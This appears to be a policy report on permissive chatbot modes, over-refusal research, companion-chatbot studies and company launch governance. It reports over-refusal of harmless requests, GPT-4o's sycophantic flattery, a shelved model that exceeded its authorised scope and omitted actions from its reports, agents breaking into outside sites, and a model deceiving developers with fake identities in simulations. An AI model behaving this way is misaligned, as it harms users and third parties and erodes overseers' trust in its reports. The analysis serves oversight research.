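The argument is strongest when the only person at risk is the adult who made the request, as with an explicit story about two invented people on a train. It is weaker when the content depicts a real person or the reader may be a minor. It also assumes that adults know what they are choosing. Jenny Kim, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs." A company can adjust a chatbot, unlike a published novel, until people find it hard to stop talking to it.

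### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal is the rejection of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process," which means stopping a running program. A model that has learned to associate the word "kill" with harm may refuse. Training a model to reject more of the harmful requests tends to make it reject more harmless ones too.

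Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two of the standard sets: XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Usually, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

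Newer models do well on the older tests for over-refusal. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, of which 5,914 were harmless, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The classic over-refusal sets were "close to saturated," so they can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

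Some refusals remained, though. Jordan repeated every refused harmless or controversial prompt four more times, which took 18,072 conversations. That implies about 4,500 refusals in the first round, or 11% of the replies to those prompts. Many of these refusals may have been reasonable, since some of the prompts were controversial.

Models sometimes refuse people who have a professional reason to ask. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers, and found that invoking legal authority could make them refuse more. Earlier cybersecurity research had found the same effect when users said they had permission.

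This work is a good argument for more accurate guardrails, but it offers little guidance on what the rules should allow. When ChatGPT refuses to write the explicit train story, it is correctly applying OpenAI's policy, so this is not over-refusal in this sense. The refusal to draw someone heavier, which OpenAI's Joanne Jang complained about, is much closer to over-refusal. A company can fix mistakes of that kind without permitting erotica.

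### Demand, revenue and whether users stay

The best public data on demand comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the service. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens on open models, which anyone can download and run, often with fewer content filters.

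Most of this role-play was not sexual. Across all models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and 15.4% under "Adult." If the mix was the same on open models, adult content was about 8% of their traffic. The true figure could be higher, since the classifier processed only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and would miss a story that became explicit later. OpenRouter's users are also unusually technical, and token counts measure the length of conversations rather than the number of people having them. Two of the authors work for a16z, an investor in Character.AI.

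Other studies also suggest that romance attracts more people than explicit sex. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance each had about six times as many. This may understate interest in explicit sex, because some of those forums ban explicit posts and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers. On Character.AI, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that only 5% of popular chatbots had descriptions of non-intimate relationships. A company could therefore meet much of the demand without allowing explicit scenes, but it would be selling the attachment that OpenAI's advisers worried about.

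The OpenRouter data gives some support to the claim that refused users go elsewhere. The share of role-play tokens going to closed models, which only their makers can run, fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open models partly to lighter filtering. Price could also explain the shift, because role-play was among the cheaper uses. And because the market was growing, closed models could have gained users even as their share fell. Switching is easier on OpenRouter, where people choose models from a menu, than for someone who has only ever used ChatGPT.

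Users who do leave may well end up with a worse product. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the five most popular companion apps and found that all five used manipulative design to get people to pay or keep using them, and that erotica was common. But as with Google's Bard and Character.AI, a careful company helps these users only if they prefer its product.

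It is harder to show that permissiveness makes money. Nolan reported that the investment firm Ark Invest estimated AI platforms for adults had captured 14.5% of the market OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. This is an investor's estimate of market share, which can grow even while companies lose heavily. Character.AI had about 21 million American accounts and still went bankrupt. On OpenRouter, role-play rivalled programming in volume but was priced at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens.

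Users also don't reliably stay. The most loyal groups that Aubakirova and colleagues tracked kept about 40% of their members into the fifth month, and most groups kept a smaller share. These figures cover all uses of a model, not just role-play. DeepSeek's models, which people used mostly for role-play and casual chat, had erratic retention, with some users leaving and later returning. Grok's downloads jumped 72% during its image scandal in January 2026, but downloads are a poor guide to whether people keep using an app months later.

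Established companion users seem more loyal. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Of these, 331 still used chatbots. Everyone had used the platform for at least a month when first surveyed, so the sample excluded people who tried it once and left.

Loyalty like this makes a permissive mode hard to withdraw, even if it was introduced as an experiment. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, many users felt a real loss, and the company reversed the decision. OpenAI also angered users in 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o, to which some had become attached. One petition drew almost 6,000 signatures, a tiny number beside ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI restored the model.

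### The order against "woke AI"

Political pressure in the United States has also favoured looser limits, at least on political speech. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Its examples of objectionable behaviour include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures.

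Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate and to indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

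The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, and under its text the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private products. It does not require any model to write erotica, insult people or drop its safety filters. Read literally, it would also count against a chatbot whose maker had secretly made it favor right-wing views.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with instructions in December. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. Agencies can ask for more, including which outputs the vendor's filters restrict. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

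The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then proposed terms that came closer to demanding permissiveness. Under its March 2026 draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's discretionary policies, which could arguably have included a company's own guardrails. By June GSA had dropped a related licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose," according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

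The final clause, in effect since October 19, is milder still. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to give factual answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content." Contractors must also report any material weakening of their guardrails within seven days, which makes it slightly harder to loosen a model quietly. In October, the Pentagon issued guidance applying the order's principles to its own purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

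The pressure may affect more than federal contracts. At the signing, Trump urged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that wants federal business, or wants to avoid a quarrel with the president, might loosen its political rules for all users. But OpenAI had relaxed its Model Spec and xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect before the order, so it can't have caused either change.

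### What chatbots do to adults who choose them

The OpenAI trial mentioned above was a joint project with MIT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

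By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The result people usually cite is that those who talked longest each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a miserable month may feel lonelier and also use ChatGPT more, without the chatbot use causing the loneliness.

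The topics are better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned them. People given personal topics became lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Both effects were small, and the analysis adjusted for talking time, which differed between the groups. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28. Character.AI's users reportedly averaged two hours a day in 2023, so the trial is a weak guide to what happens to them.

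In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute altered a chatbot model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by a chosen amount. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation, for comparison.

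The warm versions made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, they raised sadness at the end of conversations by about six points and the feeling that the chatbot understood the user by about ten. People also found the warm versions more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that warmth causes attachment, but not that the attachment made anyone ill.

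Attachment peaked at moderate warmth. The typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm by the team's measure, so a company could increase attachment without building anything as extreme as Grok's companion Ani.

A smaller experiment, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found even less evidence of harm. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

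Results over a longer period are slightly more negative. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then tried to survey them all again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. The effect was small. By this route, initial use one standard deviation higher was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

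The study is observational, and 63% of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the survey platform. The researchers corrected for the dropout as far as they could. A bigger problem is that they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. A person who lost a partner in the spring might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and the data would look much the same.

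Reviews of the field find similarly mixed evidence. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites many studies that link attachment to lower well-being, and two that found chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and notes that systematic studies are lacking.

None of the three experiments tested erotica. The nearest evidence is in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on accounts by people who felt addicted to chatbots. Those who described compulsive sexual chat mentioned easy access to content they feared others would find unacceptable, and the ability to get exactly what they wanted. These accounts show that compulsive use happens but not how often, since contented users have little reason to write about their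 experience. A defender of adult freedom would count both the easy access and the ability to tailor content as benefits. A man ashamed of a harmless fetish, for example, may be better off exploring it with a chatbot than not at all.

### Minors and people in the pictures

All the participants in the MIT, Oxford and Character.AI studies were adults. The evidence about teenagers comes from lawsuits, test accounts and company documents, which are better evidence of what a chatbot would say to a child than of how the conversation affected the child. No ethics board would let researchers assign fourteen-year-olds to a sexual chatbot, so there will probably never be a controlled trial on teenagers.

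A company doesn't need proof of harm to justify keeping minors out. Adults can accept a risk for themselves, but few people think a thirteen-year-old can accept the risks of a sexual relationship with a product. Uncertainty about harm is therefore a reason to restrict minors but let adults choose. The practical objection to an adult mode is that both groups use the same app, so the age gate may let some minors in. OpenAI's gate reportedly misclassified 12% of minors as adults, which made this objection strong, but it would weaken if the gate improved.

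Permissive modes can also harm people who never use the product, when strangers use it to undress them in photographs. The sexual image is itself the injury, so establishing harm doesn't depend on measuring effects such as loneliness. Adult freedom doesn't justify these images, because the person who chose to make them is not the person pictured. Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Some were presumably of imaginary or consenting women, but even a small fraction of that number is a lot of victims.

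### Which objections hold up

The objection to nonconsensual sexual images of real people is the best supported. It applies to a tool like Grok's photo editor and to an opt-out system that requires victims to find the pictures first, but not to nude pictures of imaginary adults or a slapstick cartoon of a prime minister.

Good experimental evidence also supports the objection to chatbots that try to win their users' affection. Warmth causes attachment, and in the one large trial that tested this, the attachment brought no benefit. This evidence counts as much against a nonsexual companion that says it misses the user as it does against Ani, so a ban on erotica would leave most of the problem in place.

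Sex deepens attachment between people, so it is plausible that erotica worsens users' attachment to a chatbot, but no trial has tested this. A suicide of the kind OpenAI's advisers feared would be rare, so a study of a thousand people would probably miss it, but a company serving hundreds of millions would still have to take the risk seriously. These fears justify introducing erotica slowly, but they don't justify banning it permanently.

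The research gives little reason to deny a verified adult an explicit short story, provided that the age check works and the chatbot doesn't act as the user's lover. It also gives little reason to oppose a voice mode that swears when subscribers turn it on, or an image generator that will draw a swastika for a history lesson. But these are among the less lucrative ways to loosen a chatbot's limits, since a short story ends after a few pages, while a companion can keep talking for as long as the user stays.

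## Which company structures let safety staff stop a launch

Before the public scandals, people inside the companies had raised the two best-supported objections to permissive modes, which concern sexual images of real people and chatbots that court their users. The table shows who objected in each of the six cases, what power they had, and what happened to them and to the launch.

| Case | Who wanted the change | Who objected | Objectors' formal power | Effect on the launch | What became of the objectors |
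|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbots, 2020–23 | De Freitas and Shazeer, later Pichai | Executives at first, later two risk reviewers | Executives could refuse; reviewers could only list risks | Executives kept LaMDA from the public; Google released Bard anyway | Not public for the reviewers |
| Grok's politically incorrect prompt, 2025 | Musk | Devin Kim, who says he complained about safety in general | Advice | None known | xAI dismissed Kim, who is suing |
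| Grok's sexual images, 2025–26 | Musk and xAI | X's safety teams, according to two people | Advice | None; limits came after the scandal | Not public |
| Meta's romantic chatbots, 2024–25 | Zuckerberg, by colleagues' accounts | Sinha, Davis and Clegg | Advice | Meta launched, but accepted one objection on paper | Clegg left in early 2025, with no reported link |
| OpenAI's image rules and Sora, 2025 | Jang for images, Altman for Sora | Hallman and Barak, mildly and after Sora's release | Advice | None known | No reported penalty |
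| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025–26 | Altman | Beiermeister, other staff and eight outside advisers | Advice | OpenAI delayed it, then shelved it for several reasons | OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister over a complaint she denies; another employee left partly over the plan |

The label "Advice" is partly a guess for xAI because nobody has published its launch procedure. Only Google's executives clearly had the power to refuse a launch, and they were not safety staff.

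### The GPT-4o update

The table shows little about how a launch review works from the inside. The most detailed public account of one is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o far too eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It passed the company's review even though some testers had noticed that something was wrong. The update was not a permissive mode, because OpenAI had not intended the behaviour.

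OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training process scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

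OpenAI then ran four kinds of check on the model. Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check." Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings and behaviour. OpenAI describes only the safety tests as able to block a launch. It also had some tests for deception and invented facts, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

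The automated results were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' vague impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was obvious. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about a day.

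The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. Training had rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-ups among its measures of success, so it favored a model that had learned to please people. The testers' unease was probably the only evidence in the review without this bias, and OpenAI gave it the least weight.

A permissive mode would benefit from the same bias. Someone who asks for an explicit story is likely to be more satisfied with the story than with a refusal, and a lonely user may rate a clingy companion very highly. User trials can show that people want a feature, but their results will probably go against an objector who is worried about dependence.

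OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The April testers could have appealed to that rule, but they would not have had a veto, because OpenAI did not say that testers could block a release themselves, or who would decide when their unease was serious enough.

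The rule is also much better suited to stopping faults than planned features. Everyone at OpenAI could agree that the flattery was a mistake, because the Model Spec discouraged it, but Altman, the chief executive, wanted adult mode. When he announced it five months later, an opponent could perhaps have cited the new rule, since OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as one of the dangers of the April update, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

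### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

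The two faults are worse together. Suppose a programmer asks the model to fix a bug, and the fix requires changing a file the model isn't allowed to edit. A model with the first fault may get around the restriction. If it also has the second, it may leave this out of its report, and the programmer will have no reason to check.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. This was unusual, because in the six permissive cases the public mostly learned what safety staff thought from leaks, lawsuits or posts after a launch. Her explanation doesn't show that she made the decision, or that she could have made it if Altman had disagreed.

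Still, the Astra objection had advantages over the objections to adult mode. It rested on a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, which OpenAI had publicly described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Releasing a worse successor after advertising that improvement would have been awkward for the company. A decline on the company's own test is also harder for a product manager to dispute than a memo about users' well-being.

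Customers' preferences also supported the safety staff's position. Hardly anyone wants a coding assistant that conceals what it has done, whereas many adults want erotica. This may have mattered as much as the measurements, because a threshold is easier to enforce when a model that fails it is also a worse product.

The bar probably depended partly on judgement. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Jain describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness." A model that stops to ask permission at every obstacle would do very well on a test of scope but be nearly useless. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide how much initiative was too much, which is the same sort of judgement as deciding how many harmless requests a chatbot may refuse.

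The timing also helped. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late September, according to Kobie, the company had also admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. After that, releasing a model more likely to exceed its instructions would have been difficult to defend. The same test results would have been much less certain to stop a launch a year earlier.

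Shelving the model hurt OpenAI, though perhaps less than the headlines suggested. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults. The safety objection stopped one version of a product, whereas Beiermeister and the advisers had opposed adult mode altogether.

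A threshold also protects people only from the risks that its test measures. On the day that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson reported that in simulations the model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive developers. The model was often aware that it might be in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI's own tests had found the same model better at staying within its scope. Both findings can be right because the tests differed, but a launch gate based only on the company's tests would have let the model through.

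### Could a content objection have a threshold?

Some objections to permissive modes could have been stated as numerical limits. Suppose that in September 2025, before Altman announced adult mode, OpenAI had decided to launch it only if its age checks treated no more than 2% (an invented figure) of minors as adults. When testing showed that the rate was about 12%, nobody would have needed to argue about whether that was acceptable. Altman could still have waived the limit, but he would have had to do so knowingly.

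The company would have to set the limit before the test, because a team that sets it after seeing the result can always choose a number, such as 15%, that allows the launch.

X's safety teams could also have used a threshold. Before xAI merged its image tools into X, testers could have uploaded a thousand photographs of consenting volunteers, asked Grok to undress them in various ways, and counted how often it complied. The test would have cost little, and a high rate of compliance would have been embarrassing to ignore. The safety teams could then have sent the results to xAI, although they would still have needed to know which team there to contact.

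Other objections are harder to turn into a pass mark. Ravi Sinha objected to underage romantic companions at Meta on principle, so a better filter would not have answered his objection. An error rate also can't settle whether adults should be able to read erotica written by a chatbot. A company that listens only to objections expressed in numbers will tend to fix its age gate without ever discussing whether it should build the product.

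### What each body can stop

AI companies have set up several bodies with some say over releases. They differ in their power and in the risks they are supposed to consider.

| Body | Can it stop a release? | Does its remit cover sexual or offensive content? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's risk reviewers, 2023 | No, by their director's account | Yes, under broad principles on safety and fairness |
| The departments that approved Meta's chatbot rules | Probably, by refusing approval | Yes |
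| OpenAI's well-being council | No | Yes, where it affects users' well-being |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, leadership can reject its advice | No, it deals with catastrophic risk |
| The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board | Yes, it can delay one | Possibly, but its formal reviews concern frontier risks |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Not under the scaling policy, which covers catastrophic risk |
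| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not directly, but it elects directors | No fixed limit on subject |

Most bodies that deal with sexual content can't stop a release. That power belongs mostly to bodies that deal with catastrophes. Meta's approvers are the main exception, but they approved the chatbot rules.

At OpenAI the formal process begins with the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards for dangerous models, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power is close to a veto, but it is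 held by directors, who meet occasionally and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. An employee worried about a launch still has to get the concern to them.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with Californian and European law. Under the framework, the company must not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough protection. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Astra's two faults are close to loss of control, since the framework lists deception and unauthorised action among the signs of it.

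Adult mode would not fit any of the four. The council feared that users would become dependent on a chatbot they loved, but the framework's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI also says it may deal with manipulation better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. The framework's measure of severe harm fits even less well. Its example is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate homes over two years, those deaths would not be a single incident.

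Companies have decent reasons to limit their strictest rules to catastrophes. A company whose directors had to vote on minor matters such as profanity would rarely release anything, and the directors would soon stop reading the papers. Offensive text is also easy to withdraw after a complaint, unlike instructions for a biological weapon. Sexual images of real people are harder to withdraw, since the victim can't recall copies that strangers have already saved. AI companions are also harder to withdraw, because their users may grieve when the company takes them away.

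OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out precautions for research, use inside the company, and release to the public. Earlier checks probably help objectors, because a project is easier to stop before it has a launch date and a marketing plan. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on the rules.

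A safety case shifts the burden of proof from the objectors to the team that wants to launch. In most of the six cases, the objectors had to convince managers that a product was dangerous before it had hurt anyone. If OpenAI had required a safety case for adult mode, the product team would have had to show that the age gate worked and that users would not become dependent. On the evidence available in January 2026, the team could hardly have done so. But the guidelines cover training frontier models and do not require a safety case for a new kind of content.

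### Anthropic's trust and scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known alternative, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and they must share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

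Giving the power to a named officer makes it clear whom a worried employee should approach, which X's safety teams did not know. However, Anthropic's scaling policy is about risks such as biological weapons and AI systems that automate AI research. A separate usage policy bans sexually explicit material, and the scaling policy would not prevent the company from lifting that ban.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that they would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its board. They can't veto a launch, but if they objected to an adult mode, they could elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors could overrule or replace the chief executive. This might work against a chief executive who repeatedly ignored safety staff, but it is far too slow to stop a feature due next week. A large enough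 majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic held back a product over safety concerns in 2026, when it restricted its Claude Mythos model to approved organisations, as Kobie noted. That decision was about the model's abilities rather than permissive content. There is no public case in which Anthropic's executives wanted a permissive content mode and its safety staff opposed it, so nobody knows how such a dispute would be resolved under the company's structure.

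Even a board with full legal power may be unable to use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. After that, directors may hesitate to block a feature he has publicly announced, even if the committee's charter allows it.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

Meta has moved away from human reviewers for most product changes. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk reviews. Previously, human assessors generally had to approve an update before it went out to billions of people. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements it must meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions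 and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The plan has some merit. Reviewers who no longer have to check minor changes, such as the colour of a button, have more time for chatbots. If a team has been doing 1,000 reviews a month and software takes over 900 of them, the same people can spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 100, unless Meta also cuts the team. Software is also consistent, and Zuckerberg's complaints about boring products can't influence it.

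A lot depends on who decides that a change is low-risk. If that decision rests mainly on the product team's answers to a questionnaire, the people who want to launch have considerable influence over whether anyone checks their work, even if they answer honestly. An engineer who adds a few lines to a chatbot's instructions may see this as a small change in tone and describe it that way, as somebody at xAI might have described the lines that told Grok to match the mood of a thread.

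Automation would not have caught Meta's worst mistake either, because the company's chatbot rules explicitly permitted romantic conversations with children. Software that checked a new character against those rules would have approved it. A human reviewer might have approved it too, but she could also have questioned the rule. The GPT-4o testers did something similar when they noticed a problem that OpenAI had no test for.

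### The dismissal of three researchers

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The report came three days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company alleged that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

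A week later, the researchers denied misconduct in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Two of these bodies are supposed to hear safety concerns before a release. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work as they had before. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

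*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

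OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be true if Korbak was doing his job but sent METR something that a policy told him to withhold. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an investigation into a break-in would involve many of them, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use. As with Beiermeister's dismissal, it would help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees in similar cases. If it usually gave a warning for a first offence, dismissing three safety researchers would look like a punishment for something else.

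The dispute matters for launches because outside evaluators give safety staff influence that doesn't depend on their rank. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. It had no veto over any OpenAI product, but its findings were public, so an executive could not quietly edit them, as two people say Jen Gennai did with the Bard evaluation at Google. But an outside evaluator usually learns what to look for from people inside the company. If employees think a careless email to METR could end their careers, they will probably send fewer, and the evaluator will miss things. OpenAI could reduce this fear and still protect its secrets by writing down exactly what staff may share with an evaluator and who can approve exceptions.

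None of the three is known to have objected to a permissive content mode, so their dismissals are only indirect evidence of what happens to people who do. Including Kim and Beiermeister, xAI and OpenAI dismissed five named people concerned with safety in about a year. The reason for each dismissal is disputed. These cases are also a biased sample, because reporters rarely write about objectors who keep their jobs.

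## Whether law, investors and app stores give internal objections force

Employees who lose an argument inside a company can sometimes win it by pointing to an outside rule. If a policy lead writes that a feature is unwise, the product chief can weigh that opinion against the expected revenue and ship anyway. But the company's lawyers have to respond to a claim that the feature is illegal, and the chief executive can't waive the rule. If the company is selling shares, the policy lead can add that it must tell investors about the risk, and the directors may be personally liable if it doesn't.

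Warning management about legal risk had already failed at least once. According to two people, X's safety teams told management that sexual images from the company's AI tools might break the law, and xAI merged the tools into X anyway. A manager who hears that a product might be illegal can still ask which law it would break, how large the fine would be, and when it would be due.

### Laws on intimate images and companion chatbots

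The answers have changed a good deal since then. These are the main rules that bear on permissive modes:

| Rule | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification tools | Bars AI systems made for non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, and systems without reasonable safeguards against them | From December 2, 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI fakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
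| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Requires a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and some protections for users the company knows are minors | From January 1, 2026 |
| British criminal law | Makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, or to create or request fake ones of adults | Sharing since January 2024, creating since February 2026 |

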